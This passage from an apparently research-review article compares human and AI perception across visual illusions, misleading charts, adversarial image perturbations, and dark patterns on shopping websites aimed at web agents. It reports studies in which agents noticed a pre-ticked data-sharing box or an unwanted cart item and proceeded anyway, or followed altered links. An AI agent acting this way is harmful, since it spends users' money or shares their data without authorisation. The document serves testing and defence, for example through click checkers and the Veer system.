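| Direction measure *D*, neutral prompt | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Direction measure *D*, truth prompt | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

The models rarely gave the illusory answer when asked for the physical fact. They usually gave it when asked how the picture looked, even if the prompt first stated that fact. Naming the illusion made no difference either. Among the prompts about how the picture looked, only the one with a warning reduced the illusory answers. A warning doesn't make the lines look equal to a person, so it may have led the models to report the physical fact instead.

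The percentages for the truth prompt are probably too high. Asking "Even so, which looks longer?" invites the model to name a line, and a model that names lines at random will name the illusory one half the time. Watanabe therefore used a second measure for the 13 illusions in which the model has to choose between two sides:

$$D = \frac{n_{\text{illusory side}}}{n_{\text{illusory side}} + n_{\text{other side}}}$$

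The count covers the normal and reversed images together and leaves out the answer "same". If the top line should look longer in 100 normal images and the bottom line in 100 reversed ones, a model that always answers "top" matches the illusion in half of the images, so its *D* is 0.5. A model whose answers always follow the strokes has a *D* of 1.

Haiku without thinking gave the illusory answer 71% of the time after being told the truth, but its *D* was only 0.55, so its choice of side had little to do with the illusion. Sonnet with thinking had an average *D* of 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 0.96). It scored 1.00 on the Müller-Lyer lines and on several illusions of size and brightness, but about 0.5 on the Ponzo illusion, in which converging lines make one of two equal bars look longer.

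The false fact prompt, which called one side bigger, tested whether Sonnet was just agreeing with whatever it was told. On control images, where neither side should look bigger, Sonnet agreed with the prompt about 84% of the time. On the illusions, it usually contradicted the prompt and named the side that the illusion makes look bigger.

Other illusions call for a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a still pattern seems to move. Watanabe compared the models' answers for these illusions with their answers for control images and often found no difference. In every setting, the models called the Fraser spiral a spiral and said that the Ouchi pattern and the Pinna-Brelstaff rings, two patterns known for apparent motion, moved or shimmered. They gave the same answers 94% to 100% of the time for controls without the feature that creates the effect. They also reported a triangle in a control for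 the Kanizsa triangle, in which the notched discs that normally suggest a triangle faced outwards.

The fifth such figure is the "rotating snakes", a still pattern of rings that people see turning. The models nearly always described the control version as rotating too. Haiku gave the same direction of rotation whatever the image showed, but Sonnet with thinking gave the direction the pattern should produce, with a *D* of 0.99. Sonnet may therefore have both recognised the figure and used its details.

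### Perceiving or reciting

*D* shows that an answer depends on the image, but a model can use the image without seeing the illusion. It could recognise the strokes, recall that the line with spreading strokes looks longer to people, find that line and name it. This would give a *D* of 1 on any new drawing of the figure, and telling the model that the lines are equal would not change its answer, because the rule it remembers is about how the lines look to people. Watanabe accepts that his data cannot distinguish a model that does this from one to which the lines look unequal.

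The Ponzo result fits neither explanation well. The illusion is famous enough for a model to recite from memory, and a model with human-like vision should see it. The drawing may be at fault. Watanabe did not test it on people, and Shinozaki and colleagues had to drop their own Ponzo image after it fooled only 28.9% of participants.

The correct answers about physical facts are ambiguous as well. Every explanation of the Müller-Lyer illusion mentions that the lines are equal, so a model could be recalling this rather than seeing it. Watanabe included images in which the lines really differed by 10%, and accuracy on them was at least 99% in three of the four settings, but these were control images without the strokes. The harder case has both the strokes and a real difference in length, and GPT-5 failed it in Sun and colleagues' study. Watanabe did not test Claude Sonnet 5.5 on this case.

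An illusion that models don't recognise is a better test of whether they are reciting a remembered explanation. *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (2026) describes one in which people misjudge where a line would lead if it continued. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-32B could not name the illusion but made the same error as people, whatever the prompt, so they probably weren't reciting. The line's true direction was present inside the model, and the bias appeared only in the late layers of the language model, so the error didn't begin in the visual stage either. Models can therefore give human-like answers through a process that is neither recitation nor much like human vision.

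Asking for the physical fact removed nearly all illusory answers, so for someone who only wants the length of a line, the wording of the question matters more than the source of such answers. The source matters more for new kinds of deceptive image. A model that recites written accounts can describe the effect of a famous figure, but it has nothing to recite about a misleading design that nobody has written about.

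### Predicting what chart readers will conclude

CHARTOM, the benchmark of 56 pairs of charts, has a second question about every chart. Bharti and colleagues asked models what fraction of typical university students the chart would mislead, and why. The correct answer is the share of their student participants who got the question about the data wrong. They call this share the Human Misleadingness Index, and it varies a great deal between designs:

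| Chart and manipulation | Sound version | Misleading version |
|---|---|---|
| Line chart, inverted vertical axis | 0.03 | 0.83 |
| Line chart, dual axes | 0.19 | 0.84 |
| Bar chart, truncated axis | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| Map, inverted colour scale | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Bar chart, compressed axis | 0.76 | 0.69 |

Ten models from 2024 and 2025 predicted these values badly, with average errors ranging from 0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.46 for Llama 3.2. Judging from the averages for each manipulation, always answering "half" would have given an average error of about 0.28, so only Gemini 2.5 Flash clearly did better. Its predictions correlated with the true values at 0.60, compared with 0.31 for the next best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most of the others predicted much the same fraction for every chart.

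Some of these models answered the questions about the data roughly as well as the students did, so reading charts was not their only difficulty. Although the manipulations that misled students most also tended to mislead the models most (a rank correlation of 0.60 across 14 groups of charts), the models could not predict which charts would mislead students most.

The index is an imperfect measure of deception because it counts every wrong answer, whatever the cause. In the compressed-axis pair, 76% of students got the sound chart wrong, more than got the misleading one wrong. Their answers had to be within 10% of the correct number, and many students probably misjudged the bars. A model that expected a sound chart to mislead few people would lose marks for a sensible prediction. Comparing the predicted and actual differences between the two charts in a pair would be a fairer test.

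Newer models may predict human errors better, but there is little direct evidence. *IPO-Mine* (2026) is a larger test, with 1,185 charts from companies' stock-market filings. Three annotators rated each chart from "highly accurate" to "highly misleading", and models are asked to rate the charts on the same scale. But these ratings record annotators' opinions, and people who think a chart is misleading may not know how many others it will fool. Bharti and colleagues measured actual errors for this reason.

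### The case for knowing human illusions

A model that warns readers about misleading charts has to predict which charts will mislead people, which is the ability CHARTOM tests. If it flags every truncated axis, it will flag many charts that mislead few people, and readers may stop paying attention to the warnings. A strong model that flags only the charts whose data it can't recover will flag almost none.

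Describing images for blind people also requires saying both what is there and what seems to be there. *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?* (Zhao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) includes a photograph of a van with a grey convertible painted on its side. Describing it as "a van and a convertible" would be false, and "a van with a painted side", though true, wouldn't explain why people are sharing the picture. A useful description would say that the van has a convertible painted on its side and that at first glance there seem to be two vehicles.

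Current models often describe a deceptive photograph without mentioning the deceptive part. Zhao and colleagues collected 650 such photographs and kept only those that had misled their annotators at first sight. When they asked models simply to describe the images, between about 30% and 60% of the answers favoured neither the illusion nor the truth. Most of these answers described less important parts of the picture and ignored the deceptive part. On direct questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 61% of the time and GPT-5.5 59%, both with thinking turned off. Zhao and colleagues suggest that training may reward vague descriptions, because a description that avoids the difficult part contains no errors.

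A model that designs charts also has to predict how they will look to people. The same values can appear as bars or as circles, but people will underestimate the larger circles. If the model checks only whether the values can be recovered from the chart, it has no reason to choose bars over circles.

A designer can also use this knowledge to mislead people. *ChartAttack* showed that language models can already produce misleading charts, and a model that could predict human errors well would presumably do more damage. But withholding the knowledge would also prevent models from giving good warnings, so it makes more sense to restrict what models do on request than what they know about human vision.

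### The case against sharing them

A model can know how an illusion looks to people without being misled by it. Shinozaki and colleagues give the example of a person who refers to "the larger red circle" when two circles are the same size and one only looks larger. A model that shares the illusion will understand which circle the person means. A model that sees two equal circles and knows how they look to people will also understand, and it can point out the mistake.

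A model that shares a person's illusions is a poor check on that person's judgment. If both overestimate the size of the same bar, their agreement will seem to confirm the error. The model also can't warn the person about an error it hasn't detected. For measuring, driving or reading medical scans, an illusion is usually just an error, and Ullman remarks that we might not want a self-driving car to make the same misjudgments as people.

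In *Illusions in Humans and AI*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue that some human illusions are worth having in models too. Their main example is Mach bands, in which the eye exaggerates the contrast where a lighter area meets a darker one. This helps radiologists notice faint boundaries between tissues, so a similar mechanism might help a model find early signs of disease.

This argument is a good one for exaggerating edges but a weaker one for making a model see the illusion as people do. Software can sharpen the boundaries in a copy of a scan and keep the original brightness values for measurement, whereas a radiologist cannot turn the effect off. A model that used the sharpened copy to find a boundary and the original to measure it would get the benefit of Mach bands without overestimating the tissue's brightness.

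## Whether more human-like vision makes models harder to deceive

A model that shared human illusions would make mistakes that people make, so the case for human-like vision rests on images that fool models but not people. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to alter a model's answer and usually hard for people to notice. It may cause a model to label a photograph of a cat as a dog, even though a person still sees a cat. If the model's vision worked like a person's, the change wouldn't affect its answer.

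Current vision-language models remain vulnerable to such changes, according to *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026). However, most of the research has used image classifiers, simpler models that sort images into a fixed list of categories.

### How invisible changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an explanation that needs only multiplication and addition. Suppose a classifier computes a score for "dog rather than cat" by multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the results. Each input is the brightness of one pixel in one colour, on a scale from 0 to 1. If every input can change by at most ε, the score changes most when each change pushes it in the same direction:

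$$\text{largest change} = \varepsilon\sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon \times n \times \text{average size of a weight}$$

where *n* is the number of inputs. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 inputs. If the average weight has a size of 0.01 and ε is 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store, the score can change by 150,528 × 0.01/255, or about 5.9. Nobody could see any one of these changes. But if the classifier converts scores to probabilities with the standard logistic formula, moving from −3 to 2.9 raises the probability of "dog" from 5% to 95%.

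Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If all the weights are equally large, random changes typically move the score by only about 0.015, nearly 400 times less. A model can therefore cope with a grainy photograph but fail on a perturbed one that looks clean. Training on random noise doesn't help much. Goodfellow and colleagues found that networks trained with it still misread 86% to 90% of perturbed handwritten digits, compared with 89% for a network trained without it.

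The linear calculation shows how tiny changes can have a large combined effect, but modern deep networks are not simple sums, so it doesn't fully explain what happens inside them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they behave in an unusually non-linear way in the direction of a perturbation, which contradicts an assumption of the linear explanation.

### Why human perception defines the error

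A perturbed photograph, unlike a chart, has no data table to settle the right answer. It is no longer quite a photograph of anything, and Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, note that its true category is philosophically difficult to define. They use the label people gave the original, assuming that such a small change cannot alter what the picture shows.

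Human perception therefore defines the error. A model that ignored every change that people ignore would make no errors of this kind, even if its vision were otherwise poor. This is the best argument for the human standard, and it doesn't require human vision to be better than machine vision in general.

Models may benefit from using visual patterns that people ignore. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes adversarial perturbations to patterns in the data that predict the right category well but are brittle and mean nothing to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical discussion of this work, points out that these patterns help classify natural images and are not just noise that a network has memorised. Relying on them is a fault only by a human standard, and removing them could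 make a model less accurate on ordinary images.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, make a geometric case for the human standard. For each category, they sampled images that a network labelled with more than 90% confidence and measured in how many directions those images varied:

$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

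where *λ* is the variance in each direction. If the images varied equally in ten directions and not at all in any other, *d* would be 10.

They started with CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, each made up of 3,072 pixel values. Real photographs of one category had a *d* of about 10, but the images that a standard network confidently assigned to that category had a *d* of about 3,060. Most of those images look like noise to people. Because the images vary in almost every direction, nearly any picture is close to one that the network would confidently classify as a cat.

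Across 18 networks, those that resisted perturbations better had a lower *d*. Even the most robust networks had an average *d* of about 250, and some of their samples looked like recognisable animals only in the categories with the lowest *d*. CLIP, a model that matches images with text and whose image encoder many vision-language models use, had a *d* above 135,000 out of a possible 150,528. Its *d* was about the same for a string of gibberish as for "a photo of a bedroom".

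Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks cannot become robust until *d* falls to human levels. However, the evidence across networks is a correlation, so training for robustness might lower *d* but protect the network in some other way. The human figure is also probably too low, because it comes from photographs in a dataset. People recognise cats in drawings and very noisy pictures too.

### Shape and texture

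People and image classifiers differ in how much they rely on shape, a difference that has been well studied. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. When people named one of the two objects, they chose the one matching the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, then a standard network.

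The researchers then retrained ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. The retrained model classified by shape 81% of the time. It was also more accurate under almost every distortion they tried, including noise and changes in contrast, though not blurring. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.1% to 60.2%, but a version trained on both kinds of picture and then again on ordinary ones reached 76.7%, so greater reliance on shape need not reduce accuracy.

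Vision-language models may already be closer to people in how much they rely on shape. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found signs that these models use shape by default, and that prompts can shift them towards either shape or texture. Language may partly explain their use of shape, since *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that adding language to the training of image classifiers makes them rely more on shape.

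None of this shows that relying on shape protects against computed perturbations, because the distortions in the 2018 experiment were not designed to fool the network. Human performance on ordinary distortions is also becoming easier for models to match. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) notes that models now outperform people on some of them. It also points out that a network can score highly for shape while getting most pictures wrong, because the score leaves out answers that match neither the shape nor the texture.

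Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, examined whether more human-like networks resist perturbations better. They compared 118 vision models on 106 tests, some of similarity to brain activity and others of similarity to human behaviour. Average similarity to brain activity explained at most 13% of the differences in robustness. Average similarity to human behaviour explained 7%, and only for the weakest perturbations. For stronger perturbations, scores on many of the behavioural tests were negatively correlated with robustness.

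A few individual tests predicted robustness much better, and the best six all concerned texture or the choice between texture and shape. This suggests that particular similarities to people matter more than overall resemblance. The researchers left out seven networks whose first stage imitates the brain's primary visual cortex, because their attack software did not work on them. They suspect earlier studies overestimated this design's robustness.

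Even the role of shape is uncertain. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) used heavily altered images that the network they were made for could still label, though other viewers mostly could not. On these images, a network that relies more on shape kept a smaller share of its normal accuracy than a second texture-based network did, by 8 to 11 percentage points. This is surprising because the changes destroyed texture but left some outlines, which should have favored the network that relies more on shape.

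### Training models on human judgements

A broader approach is to teach models which things people consider similar. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, did this in three steps:

1. They adjusted one model to imitate human answers to the question of which of three pictures is the odd one out. The data contained 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people.
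2. That model judged about ten million new sets of three photographs.
3. They fine-tuned other vision models on those judgements.

Before this training, one of the models grouped lizards with plants and fruit of similar colour or texture, but afterwards it grouped them with other animals. On sets of broadly different things, the models' agreement with the majority human answer rose from 36–57% to 66–69%. People agreed with one another 62% of the time.

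The training also improved accuracy on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that models tend to misclassify, by up to 9.5 points. This is good evidence that human judgements can make a model more reliable. But these photographs are unaltered, so the result is only weak evidence about resistance to computed perturbations. Training a model to group lizards with animals may not help if its encoder responds to changes in single pixels. *MAME*, a study of physically different images that look the same to people, found that models matched people on high-level image features but not in low-level visual processing.

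*Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) suggests that similarity to human low-level vision could matter. The study compared the image encoders of 12 vision-language models with brain scans of eight people, then tested how often each model gave in when a user disputed what was in an image. Models that more closely resembled the early visual cortex gave in less often (*r* = −0.441, 95% confidence interval −0.740 to −0.031). Overall similarity to the brain had no significant relation to giving in (*r* = −0.255).

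This evidence is weak because it comes from only 12 models. A conventional significance test for a correlation of that size gives a *p* of about 0.15. When the researchers broke the results down by six brain regions and five kinds of pressure, one of the 30 correlations was significant, which is about what chance would produce. The test also put the deception in the user's words rather than in the image, so a model might resist this kind of pressure and still fall for a perturbed photograph.

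### Adversarial training and what it costs

The standard defence against perturbations doesn't try to copy people. In adversarial training, the model learns from perturbed images that carry their original labels, and the perturbations are updated as the model changes. The aim is to make the model's worst error within the permitted range as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

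Here *x* is an image, *y* its label, *δ* the perturbation, *f* the model with its adjustable numbers *θ*, and *L* the size of the model's error. People still set the standard indirectly, because the method assumes that no perturbation smaller than *ε* changes the correct label.

In Goodfellow and colleagues' early tests on handwritten digits, adversarial training cut the error rate on perturbed images from 89.4% to 17.9% and slightly improved accuracy on ordinary digits. Photographs have proved harder. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarially trained network that correctly classified 73.71% of CIFAR-10 images under attack, then a record. It classified 93.68% of unperturbed images correctly, whereas the best networks without adversarial training get nearly 100% right.

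The lower accuracy on ordinary images fits Ilyas and colleagues' explanation, since a model that gives up brittle but predictive patterns has less information to use. Whether the protection is worthwhile depends on how many images are perturbed. If an unprotected network gets every ordinary image right and every perturbed one wrong, the protection gains 73.7 points on perturbed images and loses 6.3 on the rest, so it raises overall accuracy when more than about 8% of images are perturbed. The share is probably far lower in a family photo album, but could be much higher for a filter that people are trying to get banned pictures past.

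Adversarial training also takes a lot of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that a typical training step takes nine times the usual amount. They predicted from many training runs that accuracy under attack would level off at about 90%, however large the model and its training set became. Reaching human performance with the methods of 2024 would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 advanced chips. Researchers have nonetheless begun to apply adversarial training to vision-language models, for example in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026).

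### Perturbations that people notice too

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that the 90% limit came from the images. Three members of their team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 perturbed images that had fooled the network. The researchers judged 727 invalid because they no longer clearly showed the original object. On 39% of these, most of the human viewers made the same mistake as the network. The table is based on the assumption that people would correctly classify all the images that the network got right.

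| Viewer | All perturbed images | Without the invalid ones |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 73.7% | 79.5% |
| Average person (estimate) | 90.5% | 96.5% |

Three colleagues looking at tiny pictures are weak evidence for a human limit. But the result supports the idea that models and people can converge, because some perturbations that still fool a robust network fool people too. It also makes errors harder to define, since "deer" may be the better answer if a perturbed picture of a horse now looks like a deer to everyone.

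Perturbations made for less robust networks can also sway people, at least when they are in a hurry. Elsayed and colleagues showed 38 people perturbed pictures for about 63 milliseconds each and asked, for example, whether they had seen a cat or a dog. The changes were large enough to notice but too small to change what an unhurried viewer would generally see. Participants made more mistakes than when the same perturbation was added upside down, so poorer image quality was not the only cause.

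Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. In each main experiment, nearly 400 people saw two altered versions of the same picture and chose, for example, the more cat-like one, even if the picture showed an omelette. In one experiment, with changes of at most 2 brightness levels out of 255, people chose the version that networks would classify as more cat-like 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 85.3% for a network that had not been used to make the images. The changes influence people in the same direction as networks, but far less.

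Other evidence suggests that the overlap is small. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people could often work out which label a machine had given an adversarial image, but guessing a machine's answer is different from being fooled by the image. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement between people and networks dropped to nearly chance once the researchers controlled for the choice of images and answer options. That study used a wider range of artificial images, so it doesn't directly contradict the 52% result.

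Making models more human-like could increase the overlap between the images that deceive them and those that deceive people. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to choose between perturbations made with two networks, the participants more often chose those from the network that relied more on shape. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a similar finding, that perturbations made for robust networks fool people more easily. A human-like model would therefore be more useful to someone who wanted to influence human viewers.

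### Pictures that people see and models miss

An artist can arrange the houses and trees in a landscape so that their light and dark areas form a face. Someone who squints or steps back sees the face, but a model that focuses on detail may report only houses and trees. Pictures made of typed characters pose a similar problem, because a model may read the characters and miss the picture. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026) cites tests of abstract shapes and of such typed pictures. According to one of them, the typed pictures reveal a bias towards text in vision-language models. Images can also contain text meant for the model, which people may overlook.

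Experiments by Geirhos and colleagues suggest why a classifier could learn to neglect the larger shape. A network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right category among its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary photographs. When the researchers trained and tested the same design on repainted photographs, that figure was only 10%. Training on ordinary photographs therefore does little to make a network learn how distant parts of an image fit together.

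More human-like vision would help models with hidden pictures. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* found that removing fine detail makes models behave more like people, and blurring a landscape could reveal a hidden face in the same way as squinting. But the same blur would erase the small numbers on a chart's axis, so blurring every image would be a poor protection.

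### Charts that exploit human vision

Most people correctly identify a perturbed photograph of a cat, but they may misread a misleading chart. Most students misread CHARTOM's line charts with an inverted axis, so training a model to agree with most people would teach it to misread them too. It would also teach the model to underestimate values shown as circles, as most people do.

A model with the eyesight and patience of a careful person could still be deceived, because Correll and colleagues' participants overrated the differences between values they had read correctly. A model would judge the size of a difference better by calculating it from the values than by copying the human impression. If a chart had both a truncated axis and an adversarial perturbation, human-like vision would help only with the perturbation.

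## Manipulative web pages, human users and software agents

When a model misreads a chart, its user can still question the answer. A web agent acts on the page itself, so it may have spent money or shared personal data before the user finds out. Some websites encourage such mistakes on purpose. A dark pattern is an interface design that steers users into choices they would not otherwise make. A page for booking flights could contain three of them:

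- A preselected add-on: the box for travel insurance is already ticked, so anyone who does nothing pays for it.
- A hidden opt-out: a large button accepts data sharing, while the only way to refuse is a small grey link at the bottom of the page.
- A false countdown: a timer shows that the fare expires in ten minutes, but it starts again whenever the page reloads.

Designers aim dark patterns at people, unlike the text that attackers place in images for models to read. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the US Federal Trade Commission and its international partners found at least one possible dark pattern on 76% of the websites and apps they examined in 2024.

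A data table can't show whether a dark pattern has worked, because that depends on what the user wanted. Buying insurance, for example, is a mistake only for a traveller who didn't want it. Researchers therefore give people and agents a task, such as buying one particular item, and count anything extra the design leads them to do as a failure.

### What reaches the agent

Ersoy and colleagues describe web agents as repeating three steps:

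1. The agent observes the page, through a screenshot, the page's code or both.
2. A model receives this information with the user's goal and chooses the next action.
3. The agent carries out the action, such as a click or some typing.

An agent that works only from screenshots receives the flight page as a series of still images. The tick beside the insurance may be a few pixels wide, and the grey link doesn't appear until the agent scrolls down. A single screenshot of the countdown shows a time but no movement, so the agent would have to reload the page and compare two screenshots to discover that the timer is false. The agent has no reason to hurry, but the words "fare expires soon" are still in its input and can affect its choice.

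An agent that also reads the code gets a list of links and buttons, in which a faint link is as easy to find as a bright one. But it can still miss deception in the code itself. Shi, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, changed where a link led. The page looked the same, but the new address was in the text that the agents received. All five models tested followed the link every time, despite a general warning that websites may not be trustworthy.

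### Similar scores on real websites

*SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) compared people and agents on 55 real websites. Its browser extension added nine kinds of dark pattern to the live pages, creating 313 tasks. The 29 human participants believed they were in a simulated shopping experiment and did 10 to 20 tasks each. Afterwards, 25 of them said they had thought the added designs were part of the websites.

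Three of the five agents used a program called Browser Use, which gives the model both screenshots and page code. The other two worked from screenshots alone. People avoided 67.5% of the dark patterns, and the agents avoided between 62.4% and 68.3%. The table shows how often people and three of the agents avoided each kind.

| Dark pattern | People | GPT-5, screenshots and code | Claude Sonnet 4, screenshots and code | Claude Sonnet 4, screenshots only |
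|---|---|---|---|---|
| One option much more prominent | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Apparently compulsory extra action | 92% | 91% | 92% | 83% |
| Fake popularity or reviews | 91% | 93% | 94% | 93% |
| Pop-up advertisement | 86% | 100% | 93% | 66% |
| Wording that shames people who refuse | 85% | 94% | 88% | 97% |
| Advertisement disguised as a normal button | 60% | 69% | 47% | 84% |
| Confusing wording | 47% | 43% | 52% | 34% |
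| Preselected option | 44% | 37% | 33% | 19% |
| Hidden information | 18% | 9% | 9% | 9% |

Hidden information and preselected options were the two hardest kinds of manipulation for people and for every agent. This counts against the premise that different things mislead models and people, at least for web pages. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Guo and colleagues found no significant difference between people and any agent on any single kind. But their reported margins of error imply that most of these percentages are based on only about 30 to 45 attempts each, so the study could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points.

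The two Claude Sonnet 4 columns suggest that the input an agent receives can matter as much as the model it uses. When a pop-up had a faint closing button, Browser Use drew a box around the button, which probably made it easier to find. With disguised advertisements, the box sometimes left out the small "Advertisement" label above the button, so the button looked genuine. The agent that saw only the plain screenshot did better on disguised advertisements.

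The scores for hidden information may overstate deception, because any person or agent who never clicked to see an extra fee failed, including shoppers who didn't care about the fee. The participants were also young, well educated and used to shopping online. Earlier research found older and less educated people more susceptible to some dark patterns, so agents might do better in a comparison with the general public.

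### Different reasons for the same mistake

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied why people and agents fall for these designs. They built a mock website for each of 16 dark patterns, tested six agents on the websites and recorded the reasons the agents gave for their actions. They then observed 22 people using the same websites and interviewed them after each task.

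People tended to fail because they relied on mental shortcuts and habit. Five participants described scanning a page for whatever stood out, which made them miss hidden information. Others registered for an account they didn't need because websites often demand one.

Agents failed because they prioritized finishing the task over taking protective steps. One website had a pre-ticked box consenting to data sharing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 both detected the tick but left it because they could continue the task without changing it. Another site added an extra item to the shopping cart, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet detected the duplicate but bought it anyway. Among people who did that task on their own, 70% avoided the extra purchase.

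Even the agents' successes often had little to do with resisting manipulation. All six agents avoided the false urgency and the shaming language, but none explicitly recognised more than six of the 16 dark patterns. GPT-4o avoided one emotional appeal simply by choosing the first reasonably priced item.

If a protection works by acting on the cause of an error, people and agents can need different help even when they make the same error. Only a third of people working alone avoided the ticked consent box, and all four agents built on Browser Use failed too. Highlighting the box would help a person who had overlooked it, but it would do little for an agent that had already detected the tick and did not treat removing it as part of the task. A website that left the box empty would protect both.

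The evidence for what caused the scores is weaker than the evidence for the scores themselves. An agent's stated reasons may not be what determined its action, and people may misremember their own reasons. Tang and colleagues also used only one website for each dark pattern, so some failures may be due to the particular page rather than the pattern.

### Tests in which agents do much worse

Dark patterns usually work on people and agents at different rates. In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) tested 200 people and six agents on 600 generated tasks and 100 tasks from saved copies of real websites. In the generated tasks, dark patterns worked on people 31% of the time and on agents 60% to 79% of the time. In the website tasks, they worked on people 33% of the time and on agents 55% to 71% of the time.

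The two studies differ most on claims about popularity. In SusBench, the agent using GPT-5 avoided 93% of these claims, but in DECEPTICON they worked on a GPT-5 agent 89% of the time and on people only 18%. The tasks may explain much of the difference. SusBench's example used a popularity claim to promote a free trial that the shopper could decline. DECEPTICON included tasks such as buying "the best" air fryer, where an agent has to look for signs of quality and may mistake a false claim for one.

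DECEPTICON's generated tasks may also favour people, because an agent attempted each task during construction and the task was then revised, based on the agent's results, to make the dark pattern harder to avoid. This bias can't explain the whole gap between people and agents, since agents also did worse than people on designs from real websites. Choosing charts because they fool models creates a similar bias.

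Raising Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning limit from 256 to 16,384 tokens increased the success rate of dark patterns from 38% to 71%. In one task, a pop-up urged the agent to buy "Air Fryer B" before it sold out. With little reasoning, the agent dismissed the pop-up as marketing and chose another air fryer. With more reasoning, it closed the pop-up but later treated the message as a possible sign of quality and bought Air Fryer B.

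Part of that increase may come from agents getting further into the task, since an agent that gets stuck before the checkout can't buy the wrong thing there. With the low limit, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the user's goal in 16% of attempts, and at least 46% of attempts ended without success or deception. OpenAI's o3 showed no change with more reasoning.

These results are relevant to friction, a common idea for protecting people in which a website makes users pause or confirm before an important step. A pause could help a person who was acting on reflex, but an agent given more time may just find more reasons to believe the page.

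### Instructions and checks before a click

The simplest way to protect an agent is to give it instructions. Ersoy and colleagues found that step-by-step directions for avoiding a particular dark pattern worked best, but reduced agents' susceptibility by only about 32% on average.

Shi and colleagues compared their general warning with detailed safety rules, including one to check the cart and the total before paying. In one scenario, the website added an unwanted item to the cart. With the general warning, all five models went on to the checkout with the item every time they got that far. With the rules, they did so in 11% to 27% of cases. The rules helped much less when the website raised the total by 20% without explanation. GPT-5.1 still missed this every time, and the other models missed it in 75% to 90% of cases.

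The rules also made some agents give up on tasks. GPT-5.1 completed 53% of the tasks with unwanted items under the general warning and 9% under the rules. This drop overstates the loss, because the purchases made under the general warning had included something the user didn't order. But a person would usually remove the item and carry on, as GPT-5.1 occasionally did.

Recognising a dark pattern doesn't guarantee the right response. One question in DECEPTICON was whether users opposed not allowing the site to share their data. An agent identified the double negative as deceptive, understood that opposing meant allowing, and still chose "yes" when trying to refuse. A person in a hurry might give the same answer without working out what the question meant.

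Another approach is to check each action before the agent carries it out. Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Click That*, trained a second model to classify proposed clicks as useful, useless or deceptive. They penalised the model ten times as heavily for approving a deceptive click as for rejecting a good one. With this check, a small agent called UI-TARS was deceived by 1.5% of dark patterns instead of 23.5%, and its success rate rose from 43.5% to 58%. A smaller checking model eliminated the deceptive clicks but reduced success to 35.5%.

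Sometimes the click is right and the page is wrong. If a shop has added a warranty to the cart, "check out" is still the button a shopper needs, so blocking the click also blocks the purchase. Yang, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *Before Acting, Change the State*, built a system called Veer for such cases:

1. It works out what the user has authorised from the original instruction. Nothing on the website can add to this.
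2. It predicts what the agent's next action would do, given everything already selected on the page.
3. If the result would include something unauthorised, it plans how to undo the cause, for example by removing the warranty.
4. It carries out the plan, checks that each step worked and returns control to the agent.

They tested Veer and six other protections on an agent using GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 model. The first figure in each cell of the table is how often a dark pattern worked, and the second is how often the agent finished its task without falling for one. The first two tests use the websites that Ersoy and colleagues built, and the third uses those of Shi and colleagues.

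| Protection | One dark pattern | Several at once | Shopping test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5% / 60.2% | 54.4% / 38.2% | 37.5% / 28.6% |
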